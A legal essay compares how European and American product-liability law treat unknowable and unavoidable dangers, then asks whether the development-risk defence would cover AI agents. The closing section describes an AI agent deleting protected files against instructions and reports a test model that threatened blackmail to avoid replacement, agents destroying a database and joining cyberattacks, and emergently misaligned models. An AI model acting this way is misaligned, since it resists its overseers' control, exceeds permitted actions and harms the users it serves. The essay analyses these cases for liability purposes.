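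In *Halphen v. Johns-Manville Sales Corp.* (1986), the majority of the Louisiana Supreme Court let companies defend against claims about warnings and alternative designs by arguing that they could not have known of the danger. But it did not allow that defense for products that are "unreasonably dangerous per se", meaning that their danger, judged in hindsight, outweighs their usefulness. A claimant could therefore avoid the defense by arguing that the product should never have been sold, with or without a warning. The California Supreme Court later missed this distinction when it listed Louisiana among the states where the reason for failing to warn is irrelevant.

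The majority pointed out that Louisiana already held ordinary householders liable for dangers they didn't know about. If a tree with hidden rot fell on someone, its owner had to pay, and so did the owner of a dog that bit someone for the first time. It would be odd to treat a company that sold large numbers of dangerous products more leniently.

The state legislature disagreed, and the Louisiana Products Liability Act of 1988 abolished the per se category and excused manufacturers who could prove that the danger could not have been known from the scientific knowledge reasonably available at the time. Justice Marcus, who dissented in *Halphen*, had proposed much the same rule.

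In the California case, Carl Anderson worked as an electrician at the Long Beach Naval Shipyard from 1941 to 1976, near people installing and removing asbestos insulation. The California Supreme Court held that the companies could present evidence that nobody could have known of the risk. It thought strict liability without this limit would make a manufacturer practically the insurer of anyone who used its products. It also relied on its 1988 prescription drug decision, where it had worried that companies would develop fewer new products if later scientific advances could increase their liability.

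The court insisted that this rule still differed from negligence. A careful company might test its product, get a reassuring result and decide not to warn, although other scientists had found a danger. That might excuse it in negligence, but not under California's version of strict liability, which uses the "generally recognized and prevailing best" knowledge of the time. The European Court left open whether a finding counts if most specialists reject it. Under California's wording, it probably doesn't.

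Justice Mosk, writing separately, thought this difference from negligence was often small, because under both rules the claimant wins only if the company knew or should have known of the danger. Justice Broussard pointed out that claimants in California can avoid the issue by arguing that a product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, which does not depend on what anyone knew. In 1985 a woman who had developed toxic shock syndrome from a tampon relied only on this argument, and an appeals court held that the jury did not need to hear that companies have no duty to warn of unknowable dangers. Her claim resembles one under the European definition of a defect, without the development-risk defense.

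Massachusetts had taken its rule from New Jersey. In 1984, its highest court cited *Beshada* when it held that companies are presumed to know every risk of their products. New Jersey's highest court changed its position later that year in *Feldman*, but Massachusetts kept the rule for another 14 years.

In *Vassallo v. Baxter Healthcare Corp.* (1998), a case about silicone breast implants that had leaked into a woman's body, the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court gave up the rule that companies were liable for failing to warn of unknowable risks. The court reasoned that the law aims "to induce conduct that is capable of being performed", and that liability for unknowable risks does not serve this aim. Companies would be liable only for failing to warn of risks that were reasonably foreseeable or that reasonable testing would have revealed. They would still have a duty to warn at least buyers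 of risks discovered after the sale.

The new rule did not help the defendants. In 1976, the year it made the implants, the manufacturer received 129 complaints of ruptures, and its president rejected a stronger warning. The judges upheld the verdict on the jury's finding of negligence, so they could have decided the case without changing the law on unknowable risks.

No court had found that the danger was unknowable in any of these five cases. The New Jersey court assumed it in *Beshada*, and the trial judges in *Halphen* and *Anderson* excluded evidence on the question. For at least part of the relevant time, the companies in *Feldman* and *Vassallo* knew enough to warn. The decisions are good evidence of what judges think about unknowable dangers, but little evidence of how often such dangers occur.

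### The *Restatement* and the division among the states

Section 2(c) of the third *Restatement* follows most states in limiting warning defects to foreseeable risks. Comment m, an official note on the section, explains that nobody can specifically warn against an unforeseeable risk. It also requires sellers to do reasonable testing before they market a product, and treats them as knowing whatever that testing would have revealed.

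The word "reasonable" makes comment m more lenient than the European defense. Article 7(e) makes no exception for a test that costs more than the harm it could prevent, but under comment m the furniture company could probably have skipped its expensive test.

In 1998 the *Restatement*'s reporters listed only four states that made companies liable for failing to warn of unknowable risks: Hawaii, Massachusetts, Pennsylvania and Washington. Massachusetts dropped this hindsight rule that July in *Vassallo*. A Colorado court had already dropped it there in 1993. New Jersey applies the rule to asbestos but not to other products.

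The other states differ on who has to prove whether a danger was knowable. In Louisiana, and in New Jersey except in asbestos cases, the company has to prove that the danger was unknowable. By about 1980, Arizona and New Hampshire had passed statutes that made the state of the art an affirmative defense. In California, the claimant has to show that the danger was known or knowable. If the evidence about 1950s medicine is evenly balanced, the same electrician should win in New Jersey and lose in California.

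### The argument over hindsight liability

The argument for the defense is that liability exists to make people take precautions, and nobody can guard against a danger that nobody can know about. Liability for unknowable dangers would therefore be pointless. The Massachusetts judges reasoned more or less this way in *Vassallo*.

Nobody can take precautions aimed specifically at an unknowable danger. If the companies' account of asbestos was right, nobody in 1950 had a reason to give electricians masks. But some precautions work even when nobody knows what may go wrong. A company can test for longer, sell to a few thousand people before selling to millions, follow its customers' health, or say on the label that nobody has studied the long-term effects.

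Defenders reply that this kind of caution has no natural limit. Any new product might have an undiscovered danger, and a company can't tell whether another year of testing would find it. Labels may not help either, since the California Supreme Court warned that companies could escape liability by printing warnings too broad to be useful. On this view, the duty to test reasonably already requires as much caution as makes sense.

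That reply is convincing about vague labels but less so about testing. Under the reasonable-testing rule, a jury decides years later how much testing was enough, and it knows far less about the product than the company does. Without the defense, the company decides for itself and pays if it was wrong. It might then test more sensibly, or it might abandon useful products out of fear, as the California judges expected.

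The claim that the *Beshada* and *Halphen* judges rejected most firmly was that liability exists to make people take precautions. They thought that liability also exists to compensate the injured, and that a company that profits from a product should bear the loss before an innocent victim does. Existing law partly supports them, because a company already has to pay for harm from a manufacturing defect that no care could have prevented.

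Defenders of the state-of-the-art defense can distinguish unknowable dangers from manufacturing defects. A bottling company knows from experience roughly how many of its bottles will burst, even if it doesn't know which ones. It can therefore decide whether better inspection is worth the money and include the remaining cost in the price. It can't make such an estimate for an unknowable danger. Wade also argued that compensating the injured should not be the sole basis for liability, especially when the company is no more able than the victim to insure against an unknown risk.

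Wade's comparison is doubtful. The Louisiana Supreme Court conceded that companies might be unable to insure against some of these losses, but thought them better able than consumers to negotiate for coverage and raise prices. A sick pipefitter can't do either of those things. The stronger argument for the defense is that compensation doesn't have to come from the manufacturer. A public fund or an insurance scheme, like the Swedish one for medicines, could pay everyone who is injured, including people who can't prove which company's product harmed them and people harmed by a manufacturer that has since gone bankrupt.

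Even if both premises are true, they show that liability is pointless only if courts can tell which dangers were unknowable. Some companies that plead ignorance knew of the danger, and others never looked. The *Halphen* majority worried that a company that had known would escape liability because the victim could not prove when the knowledge became available. A rule with no exceptions would hold that company liable, but it would also hold honest companies liable.

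*Feldman* keeps the defense but, as a compromise, makes the company prove it. This addresses most of the worry, because a company relying on the defense must explain what it knew and what it did to find out. The compromise works less well when the company controls nearly all the research on its product. There may be no outside studies to contradict the company, and a lack of evidence could mean either that the danger was unknowable or that the company did not look for it.

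## Dangers that are known but cannot be removed

A company that sells a product despite knowing of a danger can argue only that nobody knew how to detect or remove it. This defense usually fails in Europe. In the United States, it often succeeds if every unit carries the danger and the seller gave a warning. For activities such as blasting with dynamite, one reason for imposing liability is that no amount of care can remove the danger.

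### A virus without a test

The leading European judgment on known unavoidable risks is the Queen's Bench Division's *A and others v National Blood Authority and another* (2001). The claimants were 114 people who had caught hepatitis C from blood or blood products since March 1, 1988, the day the British Consumer Protection Act took effect. One was a seven-year-old boy who had a transfusion after a road accident and later cleared the virus. Another was a 45-year-old woman who went into the hospital for routine surgery, developed cirrhosis and eventually needed a liver transplant.

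Doctors had known since the 1940s that transfusions could pass on hepatitis. They began testing blood for hepatitis B in the early 1970s, but patients still fell ill, and by 1975 researchers had concluded that some other agent was responsible. They called the disease non-A, non-B hepatitis because they had ruled out the hepatitis A and B viruses but had not identified the agent. British specialists thought between 1% and 3% of blood carried the agent.

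Chiron, an American company, announced in May 1988 that it had identified the hepatitis C virus. Its licensee published details of a test in April 1989. Blood centers in England and Wales started using a test on September 1, 1991. So at the start of the period the blood service knew that perhaps one bag in a hundred would infect a patient, but could not tell which.

The claimants did not allege carelessness. They argued that the blood was defective whether or not anyone could have done better.

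### Entitled to expect the impossible

The 1985 Directive requires courts to take all circumstances into account when they decide what safety people are entitled to expect. The National Blood Authority argued that one of those circumstances was that nobody could have avoided the infection. It said people could expect a blood service to take every available precaution, but were not entitled to expect a level of safety that nobody could achieve.

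Mr Justice Burton held that avoidability was not a relevant circumstance. Patients expect the blood to be safe and have no expectations about screening programs. Burton saw no reason why they should be entitled to expect less because the danger was unavoidable, when nobody had told them so.

He also relied on the purpose of the Directive, which was to spare injured people from having to prove negligence. By then he had heard some 20 days of evidence on what the blood service could have done and when. Both sides had carefully avoided the word "negligence", but he thought the evidence amounted to an inquiry into fault. If avoidability counted, every claimant would have to go through a similar inquiry.

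His best argument concerned the development-risk defense, which the producer has to prove under strict conditions. If a producer could argue that an unavoidable danger is not a defect, it would hardly need the defense, and the claimant would have the burden of proof. On the Authority's argument, producers in Finland and Luxembourg, which do not allow the defense, could still have avoided liability on the broader ground that the danger was unavoidable.

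Under Burton's ruling, a dangerous product is not necessarily defective. A risk can lower the safety people are entitled to expect, but only if the public knows of it and accepts it. Nobody can complain that whisky damages the liver, for example, because drinkers know that it does. The risk of non-A, non-B hepatitis did not meet this test, because doctors knew about it but told patients only if asked, and patients very rarely asked.

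The Authority also argued that all blood carries the risk, so no bag was worse than any other. Burton called this "very philosophical". By the same reasoning, the one tire in a million with a weak spot in its rubber would be no worse than the rest. He classed the infected bags as non-standard products, meaning ones that differ from what the producer intended, and compared them with the 99 bags in 100 that harmed nobody. He did not think it mattered whether American lawyers would call the infection a manufacturing or a design defect.

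CMS's *The Hepatitis C case*, a note from the time of the judgment, called the ruling on avoidability questionable, and later English judges have partly agreed. In *Wilkes v DePuy* (2016), about a steel hip implant that broke, Mr Justice Hickinbottom thought that the ease of avoiding a risk could sometimes affect what people are entitled to expect. Mrs Justice Andrews took a similar view in *Gee v DePuy* (2018), another case about artificial hips. Both cases concerned implant design, so they leave Burton's result on the infected blood largely unaffected, but his wider statement that avoidability never matters is no longer safe to rely on in England.

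### A defense that works once

The Authority also relied on the development-risk defense, so Burton had to decide what Article 7(e) means by "the existence of the defect". Everyone agreed that the defect was the infection, and that the blood service knew some blood was infected. The Authority said the phrase referred to infection in the individual bag, where nobody could have found the virus, while the claimants said it referred to infection in blood in general.

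The wording does not settle the question. The Authority's reading required adding "in the product in question" after "defect", while the claimants' reading required "the existence of the defect" to mean something closer to the risk of it. A neighboring defense, for defects that arose after the product left the producer, seems to refer to the individual product, and Burton accepted that this point in the Authority's favor had some force.

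He decided the question by looking at the defense's purpose, which was to avoid discouraging innovation by protecting producers from liability for dangers that nobody knew about. If the defense also covered known dangers, a producer could keep selling a product that it knew would injure one buyer in a hundred without ever compensating the injured, because it could not identify them in advance. Burton held that once accessible knowledge reveals a danger, anyone who continues to supply the product does so at their own risk.

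A producer can use the defense for a flawed unit only until the problem becomes known. Suppose a company makes heart valves from animal tissue, and one valve in 5,000 carries a microbe that no scientist has ever described. The company has a defense against claims by the first patients to fall ill. Once a laboratory publishes the discovery, the company has no defense for the valves it sells afterward, even if the only way to find the microbe is to cut the valve open.

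Burton drew support from Advocate General Tesauro's opinion in *Commission v United Kingdom*. Tesauro had written that a producer can protect itself against foreseeable risks by doing more research or buying insurance. A producer can buy insurance even if it cannot find the bad units.

### What screening could have done

In case a higher court disagreed with him, Burton also decided what would have followed if avoidability did matter. To do so, he had to work out when the blood service should have started testing.

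Even before the virus had a name, blood services could use *surrogate tests*, which look for something that tends to accompany an infection. One measured ALT, a liver enzyme whose level rises with hepatitis but also with obesity or heavy drinking. Another looked for antibodies to hepatitis B, because donors who had once had that disease were thought more likely to have been exposed to the unknown virus too, for instance by injecting drugs. Germany had tested for ALT since 1965, and American blood banks began using both tests in September 1986. A Council of Europe committee declined to recommend them generally in 1987, warning that they could severely reduce the number of donors in some countries.

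Burton asked whether a precaution shown to materially reduce infections had more advantages than disadvantages. He concluded that the United Kingdom should have introduced both surrogate tests by March 1, 1988, and begun screening for hepatitis C itself by March 1, 1990, the date France started and 18 months before the British program did. Harold Gunson, a former national medical director of the blood service and a witness for the Authority, accepted that in retrospect the service should have handled it differently. On Burton's findings, the blood was defective throughout the period even under the Authority's own view of the law.

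The Authority would have done better on the defense. If Article 7(e) concerned the individual bag, the Authority only had to prove that the best available tests would probably have missed the infection in that bag. Before March 1990, the two surrogate tests together would have caught about 40% of infected donations, so they would probably have missed the infection in any one infected bag, and the defense would have succeeded. After that date, the new test would have caught about 90% of infections with the most common strain and, combined with the surrogate tests, well over half of the others, so the defense would have failed.

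The ruling that the defense concerns blood in general therefore decided the claims of everyone infected in the first two years. The Authority's reading also has a weakness. Under that reading, a blood service that omitted a test able to save 40 of every 100 victims would have paid none of them, while one that omitted a test able to save 60 would have paid all 100.

Under Burton's main ruling in *A and Others v National Blood Authority and another*, the claimants would have won even if no test had existed anywhere. BIICL's case summary gives the missing tests as the reason the blood was defective, but that was only his alternative ground.

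### The Amsterdam transfusion and the exploding bottle

Two years earlier, a court in Amsterdam dealt with a similar claim in *Scholten v Foundation Sanquin of Blood Supply*. Scholten caught HIV from a transfusion although the blood bank had tested the blood. The donor had only just contracted the virus and was still in the "window period", before the usual test could detect it. The blood bank put the chance of such an infection at one in a million.

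The judges held that the blood was defective because the public did not generally know about the remaining risk and was entitled to expect blood without HIV. But they accepted the development-risk defense and ruled against Scholten, because a more sensitive test was not yet practical for screening donations.

In 1995 the German Federal Court of Justice decided a case about a mineral-water bottle that exploded and injured someone. The cause was a hairline crack, which the company had missed despite seven inspections using the latest technology. The court held that consumers expect a bottle to be free of even microscopic damage, whether or not the damage can be detected. It rejected the development-risk defense because the danger of reusable bottles filled with carbonated drinks had long been known.

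The English, Dutch and German judges all held that the product was defective, even if the producer had done its best to make it safe. They disagreed only about the defense. The German and English judges asked whether anyone could have known that the danger existed, while the Dutch judges asked whether anyone could have detected it in the particular blood donation. The size of the risk made no difference, so Scholten would have won under the English rule even though the risk was one in a million. The German bottler would probably have escaped liability under the Dutch rule.

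*Scholten* is weak authority for the Dutch view. It came from a lower court, and Burton could not tell whether anyone had argued the point there. An Australian court had also asked whether the defect could be discovered in the individual product, in a case about oysters that carried hepatitis A. But the Australian statute refers to "that defect" in the goods the claimant received, which supports this reading more easily than the European wording does.

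Some lawyers read the German judgment as excluding all manufacturing defects from the defense. Burton disagreed, since a flaw in a single unit can also come from a problem nobody has met before, as with the first infected heart valves.

### A supplier with no choice

The Authority also objected that it had no choice about supplying blood. A company that learns of a danger it cannot remove can withdraw the product, but the blood service had a duty to supply hospitals, and patients would have died if it had stopped. It is hard to say that such a supplier acts at its own risk. On this view, Burton had made a public service the insurer of its patients.

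It was potentially expensive insurance. CMS reported estimates that 3,000 to 5,000 people had hepatitis C from transfusions. Health officials feared a bill of hundreds of millions of pounds if courts applied the ruling to every unpreventable injury to a patient.

Burton answered that a duty to supply blood does not include a right to leave the injured without compensation. He thought it contrary to the Directive's purpose for a producer to keep supplying a product with a known risk without accepting responsibility for the injuries, "by insurance or otherwise". The Directive has a separate defense for defects caused by compliance with mandatory regulations, but the Authority did not rely on it. Six weeks later, the European Court of Justice took a similar approach to public bodies in *Veedfald*, a Danish case in which a defective fluid had ruined a kidney before a transplant. It held that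 a hospital could not escape liability on the ground that public funds paid for the treatment.

The complaint is right about prevention. Liability could not make the blood service supply less blood, and it could not produce a test before anyone had found the virus. But the patients had no more choice than the service did. Everyone benefits from having a blood supply, and without compensation a few patients would have borne the whole burden of the infections. The better objection is that Parliament could have set up a compensation fund for them without a three-month trial.

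### Comment k

American judges had faced the same problem three decades earlier. In *Cunningham v. MacNeal Memorial Hospital* (1970), the Illinois Supreme Court held that a hospital could be strictly liable for blood infected with hepatitis, although no one could detect the virus. The state legislature responded by protecting blood suppliers. Most other states now have similar "blood shield" statutes, which usually require a patient given infected blood to prove negligence, but Britain has none.

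The argument in *Cunningham* was partly about comment k, an official note to Section 402A of the second *Restatement*. Comment k covers "unavoidably unsafe products", which nobody can make safe for their ordinary use with present knowledge. Its main example is the rabies vaccine of the time, which could cause serious harm but protected people from a disease that always killed. Under comment k, such a product is neither defective nor unreasonably dangerous if it is properly prepared, comes with a proper warning, and is useful enough to justify its risks.

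The Illinois judges held that comment k applies only to pure products, such as a vaccine that is dangerous even when made exactly as intended. Under that reading, it does not cover infected blood, because the infection is an impurity.

In 1980 the American Chamber of Commerce in Belgium asked for the Directive to include language on unavoidably unsafe but useful products, modeled on comment k. The drafters did not add any. In Europe, the maker of a useful but dangerous drug must instead show that the public knows and accepts the side effects.

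Page (1983), in *Generic Product Risks*, explained why dangers like those of the drug DES are awkward for product law. A knife is dangerous because it is sharp, and buyers want it sharp. The cancer DES caused had nothing to do with how well the drug worked, but the only way to remove the danger was to take the drug off the market.

Page found comment k too ambiguous to settle such cases. Its last words refer to a "known but apparently reasonable risk", but it also mentions new and experimental drugs whose safety nobody has had time to establish. If the comment covers only known risks, it makes sense as a rule about choice, because the seller warns and the patient or doctor decides. That reasoning does not work for an unknown danger. Page wanted strict liability for unknown dangers that every unit of a product shares, partly as a modest incentive to improve safety. He would have made producers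 liable in many of the cases where the European defense excuses them.

Most judges instead used comment k as a negligence rule. One New Jersey judge remarked in a DES case that the comment's rules "are not strict liability rules at all".

### *Brown v. Superior Court*

The California Supreme Court gave drug companies the broadest protection in *Brown v. Superior Court* (1988), a case brought by people whose mothers had taken DES while pregnant with them. The court held that a company is not strictly liable for the design of a prescription drug. A patient can still sue if the company was careless, sold a drug with a manufacturing defect, or failed to warn of a danger it knew or could have known about.

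In 1985 a lower court in California asked trial judges to decide drug by drug whether a product was unavoidably dangerous. The California Supreme Court rejected this because a company could not know before a trial which rule would apply to its drug. It protected all prescription drugs instead. People need medicines in a way they don't need lawnmowers, and the judges feared strict liability would raise prices and keep useful drugs off the market.

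The protection in *Brown* therefore extends well beyond dangers that nobody could remove. A company whose competitor sells an equally effective drug without the side effect has the same protection as a company that sells the only treatment. The patient can allege carelessness but has to prove it. Many other state courts have decided drug by drug whether the protection applies.

The third *Restatement* has a different rule, which is also generous to companies. A prescription drug has a design defect only if doctors who knew its risks and benefits would not prescribe it to any class of patients. Even thalidomide passes that test today, because doctors prescribe it for multiple myeloma and for a complication of leprosy.

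All these rules still require the company to warn, but in the United States warning the doctor is normally enough. That principle would have helped the English blood service, since the doctors knew about the hepatitis risk. Burton held that what the doctors knew was irrelevant because they had not passed it on, another ruling that CMS considered questionable.

### No safer design

Many American courts require the plaintiff to show that a reasonable alternative design existed. This rule protects the seller of an ordinary product, such as a car or a machine, when nobody can remove its danger.

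Suppose a power saw without a guard injures one user in 1,000 each year. If a $30 guard would prevent half the injuries and leave the saw usable, the saw is probably defective without it. If nobody knows how to make a workable guard, the saw has no design defect, however many people it injures. The maker must still warn of any danger that is not obvious. The claimant does not need to build a guard, because an expert can testify that one was practicable when the maker sold the saw. An American design trial is mostly about whether the danger was avoidable, a question Burton excluded from the English case.

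Whether a danger can be avoided depends largely on what counts as another version of the same product. In *Dreisonstok v. Volkswagenwerk* (1974), a passenger badly hurt in a Volkswagen microbus argued that an ordinary car would have protected her better. The microbus had its front seats close to the front of the vehicle to leave more room for people or cargo. A federal appeals court refused to compare it with ordinary cars because buyers had chosen it for that space. If the court had treated both simply as ways of carrying passengers, the ordinary car would have been a safer design already on the road. Producers therefore have good reason to describe their products narrowly, since a danger that is unavoidable in a microbus can be easily avoidable in passenger vehicles generally.

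Not every state requires plaintiffs to prove that a safer design existed. In *Potter v. Chicago Pneumatic Tool Co.* (1997), the Connecticut Supreme Court refused to require this proof from shipyard workers who had injured their hands by using vibrating tools for years. It reasoned that some products are unreasonably dangerous even though no one can make them safer.

### Condemning a whole product

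If no version of a product is safe, a claimant can argue that nobody should sell it. Lawyers call this *category liability* because it would condemn every product of that type rather than one design. American courts have rarely accepted the argument. The Louisiana Supreme Court did so in *Halphen* (1986) with its rule on products that are unreasonably dangerous per se, and two other state supreme courts accepted versions of it in the same decade.

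In *O'Brien v. Muskin Corp.* (1983), a young man dived into an above-ground swimming pool containing about three and a half feet of water. His hands slid apart on the vinyl bottom and he hit his head. Although nobody had shown that a better lining was available, the New Jersey Supreme Court held that a jury could find the pool defective if its risks outweighed its usefulness.

In *Kelley v. R.G. Industries* (1985), a robber had shot a grocery worker with a cheap, short-barreled handgun. Maryland's highest court did not consider the gun defective, since it had worked as intended. But the court created a new kind of strict liability for makers and sellers of such guns, which it thought were of little use except to criminals.

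Statutes reversed all three decisions, New Jersey's in 1987 and Louisiana's and Maryland's in 1988. New Jersey's statute left an exception for egregiously unsafe products with little or no use. The third *Restatement* leaves room for a similar exception covering designs that are "manifestly unreasonable", such as a toy gun that fires hard pellets at children.

Judges who reject category liability usually say that legislatures should decide whether adults may buy alcohol, cigarettes or guns. Supporters can reply that damages are not a ban, because the seller can stay in business if buyers will pay a price that covers the injuries. Burton told the blood service roughly the same thing. But this reply is weaker when a product's injuries cost more than buyers will pay, because liability would then remove the product from the market, as a ban would.

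### Blasting and other abnormally dangerous activities

In November 1962, contractors building a tunnel in Brooklyn set off 194 sticks of dynamite. The explosion wrecked a nearby garage and damaged a car inside it. The owners did not try to prove that the contractors had been careless.

Under an old New York rule, people whose property was damaged by blasting could recover without proving carelessness only if the blast had thrown debris onto their property. In *Spano v. Perini Corp.* (1969), the state's highest court abolished that condition and held the contractors liable whether debris or vibration had caused the damage. The judges accepted that blasting was lawful and often necessary, but decided that the people who blast for profit should pay for the damage, rather than a neighbor who had nothing to do with it.

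American law calls blasting an *abnormally dangerous activity*. Anyone who carries on such an activity is liable for the kind of harm that makes it dangerous, even after taking the utmost care. Section 520 of the second *Restatement* lists six factors for identifying one:

- there is a high degree of risk of some harm;
- the harm is likely to be great;
- reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk;
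- the activity is not a matter of common usage;
- it is inappropriate to the place where someone carries it on;
- its dangers outweigh its value to the community.

No single factor is decisive. The third *Restatement* reduced the test to two conditions. The activity must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone uses reasonable care, and must not be in common usage.

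The leading modern case on the role of care is *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid* (1990). A rail car leaked acrylonitrile, a flammable and toxic chemical, near Chicago, and the railroad sued the shipper after having to pay nearly $1 million for the cleanup. Judge Richard Posner held that strict liability did not apply because careful maintenance and handling of rail cars can prevent such leaks, so negligence law was adequate. In his view, strict liability is for accidents that care cannot prevent, where the remaining options are to move the activity, change it or do less of it.

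So the fact that the danger cannot be removed excuses the maker of the unguarded saw but is part of the case against the blaster. One reason is the relationship between the parties. The buyer of a saw can see the blade and decide whether the tool is worth the risk, while the owner of the garage got nothing from the tunnel work and had no say in it. Similarly, under the third *Restatement*, people who approach the activity to gain some benefit from it cannot recover under this kind of strict liability. But this explanation is incomplete, because product law applies the same design test to bystanders, who did not choose the product either.

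Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities is narrow. Driving kills far more people than blasting, but it is too common to qualify. The doctrine usually covers the people who carry on the activity, not those who sell them the equipment. The Maryland judges in *Kelley* refused to apply it to a gun manufacturer, so they had to create a new rule. And because the third *Restatement* requires a foreseeable risk, the doctrine doesn't cover a danger that nobody could have known about.

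The table assumes that the producer took reasonable care and gave the warnings the relevant law requires. The unknown danger is one that every unit shares.

| Rule | Nobody could know of the danger | Known, but undetectable in the individual item | Known, in every unit, with no safer version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Not liable | Not liable if supplying the product was reasonable | Not liable if supplying the product was reasonable |
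| 1985 Directive, as read in Germany and in the English blood case | Not liable, except where a state excludes the defense | Liable, unless the public knows and accepts the risk | Liable, unless the public knows and accepts the risk; later English judges may also consider avoidability |
| 1985 Directive, as read in Amsterdam | Not liable, except where a state excludes the defense | Not liable | Liable, unless the public knows and accepts the risk |
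| Third *Restatement*, ordinary products | Not liable | Liable for a manufacturing defect; most states exempt blood | Not liable, unless the design is manifestly unreasonable |
| *Brown*, prescription drugs in California | Not liable | Liable for a manufacturing defect | Not liable |
| Abnormally dangerous activity, third *Restatement* | Not liable | Liable if the activity is uncommon and the risk highly significant | Liable if the activity is uncommon and the risk highly significant |

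## Whether the defenses would cover an AI system

Suppose a woman asks an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks by itself, to free up space on her computer. She tells it not to touch her folder of family photographs. The agent deletes the folder and then the backup copy. The company that sells the agent had tested it for months and had never seen it do this.

If the company pleads the development-risk defense, the outcome depends mostly on how the court describes the defect. The court could accurately say that the agent sometimes acts against instructions. People knew that about AI agents before she bought hers, so the defense would fail. The court could also accurately say that this agent deletes a protected folder and its backup when a disk is nearly full. Perhaps nobody could have discovered that, so the defense might succeed.

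### What developers have already published

Much of the evidence for the broad description comes from AI developers. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it published a *system card*, a report on the model's tests. In one test the model worked as an assistant at an invented company. It read emails suggesting that an engineer would soon replace it with another model, and that he was having an affair. In 84% of runs it threatened to reveal the affair, even when the emails described the new model as sharing its values. Anthropic had built the scenario to leave few other ways of avoiding replacement, so the figure is weak evidence of how the model behaves in ordinary use.

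In one example from ordinary use, a coding agent made by Replit deleted a customer's live database in July 2025 after he had told it to change nothing.

Larger incidents followed in 2026. In August, METR, which tests AI systems, reported that about 700 OpenAI agents taking part in a security evaluation had joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. In September, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, tested without some of the usual safeguards, had completed an unrequested cyberattack in 29.2% of simulated runs.

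These reports count against every seller, because the European test does not depend on what a particular producer has read. A company could still argue that findings about other firms' models prove nothing about its own. The toxicologists in the earlier example had studied the same glue the furniture company used, whereas two AI models can differ greatly. But this argument gets weaker as more developers report similar failures.

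### How broad the description should be

The English hepatitis judgment supports the broad description, because the blood service lost the defense once people knew that some bags were infected. Testers of an AI model are often in the same position, since they know roughly how often the model misbehaves but not on which occasions.

Under the Amsterdam court's narrower approach, the company would only have to show that no test could have revealed what the agent would do on that woman's computer.

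However, describing the risk very broadly would rule out the defense for whole industries. Every drug company knows that new medicines sometimes have side effects that no trial has revealed. If such general knowledge defeated the defense, no drug company could ever use it, and neither could anyone who sells software, since all software has bugs. Knowing that AI models sometimes misbehave is no more informative than knowing that drugs sometimes have side effects.

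Mr Justice Burton pointed out that a producer can insure against a known danger, but a company has to know roughly what kind of harm to expect before it can buy insurance, print a useful warning or restrict a product. A court could therefore ask whether accessible knowledge revealed this kind of harm clearly enough for a company to act on it. Knowing only that models sometimes misbehave would not meet that standard, but knowing that agents sometimes delete things users want to keep would, because the company could make the agent ask before deleting anything.

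Under this standard, the defense would still cover some AI defects unrelated to alignment, such as a voice assistant whose artificial speech triggers seizures in people with a nerve condition that no doctor has yet described. The failures that alignment researchers have described most often are disobeying instructions, deceiving users and exceeding permissions, so these are the hardest to present as unknown. A company that sells an agent with these tendencies is more like the blood service than the maker of DES.

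### Surprise is not enough

A failure can surprise every expert and still be discoverable. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained an OpenAI model on about 6,000 examples of code with hidden security holes. The model then gave hostile or dangerous answers to unrelated questions, about 20% of the time on a set the researchers had selected. Before that work, a company that had trained a chatbot the same way could have truthfully said that nobody had described the effect. But anyone who asked the chatbot those questions would have seen the answers. The European defense fails if existing tests would have revealed the defect, so the company would probably be liable.

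The difficult cases are rare failures. Suppose the agent deletes a protected folder once in every 10 million tasks. If the company runs a million random tests, it has just under a 10% chance of seeing this happen, and it would need about 7 million for an even chance. The cost of those tests is no excuse in Europe, so the woman's lawyers could argue that the company should have run them.

The company has a better argument than cost, which is that random tests are informative only if they resemble what customers will ask, and nobody knows that before launch. Her lawyers might reply that anyone could have discovered the defect by giving the agent her exact instructions on a computer like hers. Accepting that reply would abolish the defense for software, because someone can always reproduce a failure after learning how to trigger it. A court should probably ask what a thorough search could have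 found without that knowledge.

But the company cannot rely on rarity for long. If customers give the agent 100 million tasks a day, about ten customers will lose a folder on the first day. The defense may protect the company against those ten, but it will have received complaints by the end of the week.

### What the 2024 Directive covers

The European Union's 2024 Directive matters for AI whichever description a court prefers. The 1985 Directive did not mention software. According to The Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026), the new one covers software however a company supplies it, including through the cloud, and counts a provider of an AI system under the EU's AI Act as a manufacturer. A free chatbot is also a product if a company supplies it in the course of business.

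Many AI products contain a model that another company made. If a defective model makes an app defective, the injured person can claim the full amount from either company. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, she can also sue its importer or its authorized representative. Companies can't avoid this liability through their terms of service, because Article 15 forbids contracts that limit liability to the injured person. A court may reduce the damages if she was partly at fault, but not because a hacker was also at fault.

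Article 4 also counts a company as a manufacturer if it develops a product only for its own use. An agent that a firm builds for its own warehouse in Rotterdam therefore falls under the Directive once the firm starts using it. This could matter for AI developers, who often use their models internally before releasing them. But the rule depends on the product's first use in the Union, and it is unclear whether a model running on a computer in California is in use in the Union when it breaks into a computer in Lisbon.

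Only human beings can claim, and only for certain losses:

- death and personal injury, including medically recognized psychological harm;
- damage to property, except the defective product itself and property used only for professional purposes;
- loss or corruption of data not used for professional purposes.

The woman's photographs count as data, but the Directive leaves compensation for their sentimental value to national law, so she may get little more than the cost of trying to restore them. Replit's customer could not have claimed for business records, and Hugging Face could not have claimed because it is a company. Someone whose agent makes a ruinous investment has no claim either, because he has lost money without any injury or damage to property. Much of the harm that disobedient agents are likely to cause therefore falls outside the Directive, and the victims must rely on contract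 or negligence.

The Directive excludes free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity. A student who publishes an open-source model as a hobby is therefore not liable under it. A company that builds the student's model into a paid product may be liable for the model's defects, so customers may still be protected. It is less clear when a large company that gives away a model is acting commercially.

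### Proving what happened inside a model

Usually nobody can say exactly why an AI model produced a particular output. Under ordinary rules of proof, this would make it harder for an injured person to prove a claim. The Directive shifts much of that difficulty to the company.

If the company disobeys an order to disclose its test results or the agent's logs, the court presumes that the agent was defective. The court also presumes a defect if the woman shows that the agent broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage. If the technology is so complex that proof is excessively difficult, she only has to show that a defect is likely. The company can rebut any of these presumptions. She may not need most of them, because a court would probably treat the agent's deletion of a folder she had told it to leave alone as an obvious malfunction.

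The company would then have to plead that the defect was undiscoverable, perhaps without knowing what the defect was. The claimant therefore benefits more than the company when nobody understands the model.

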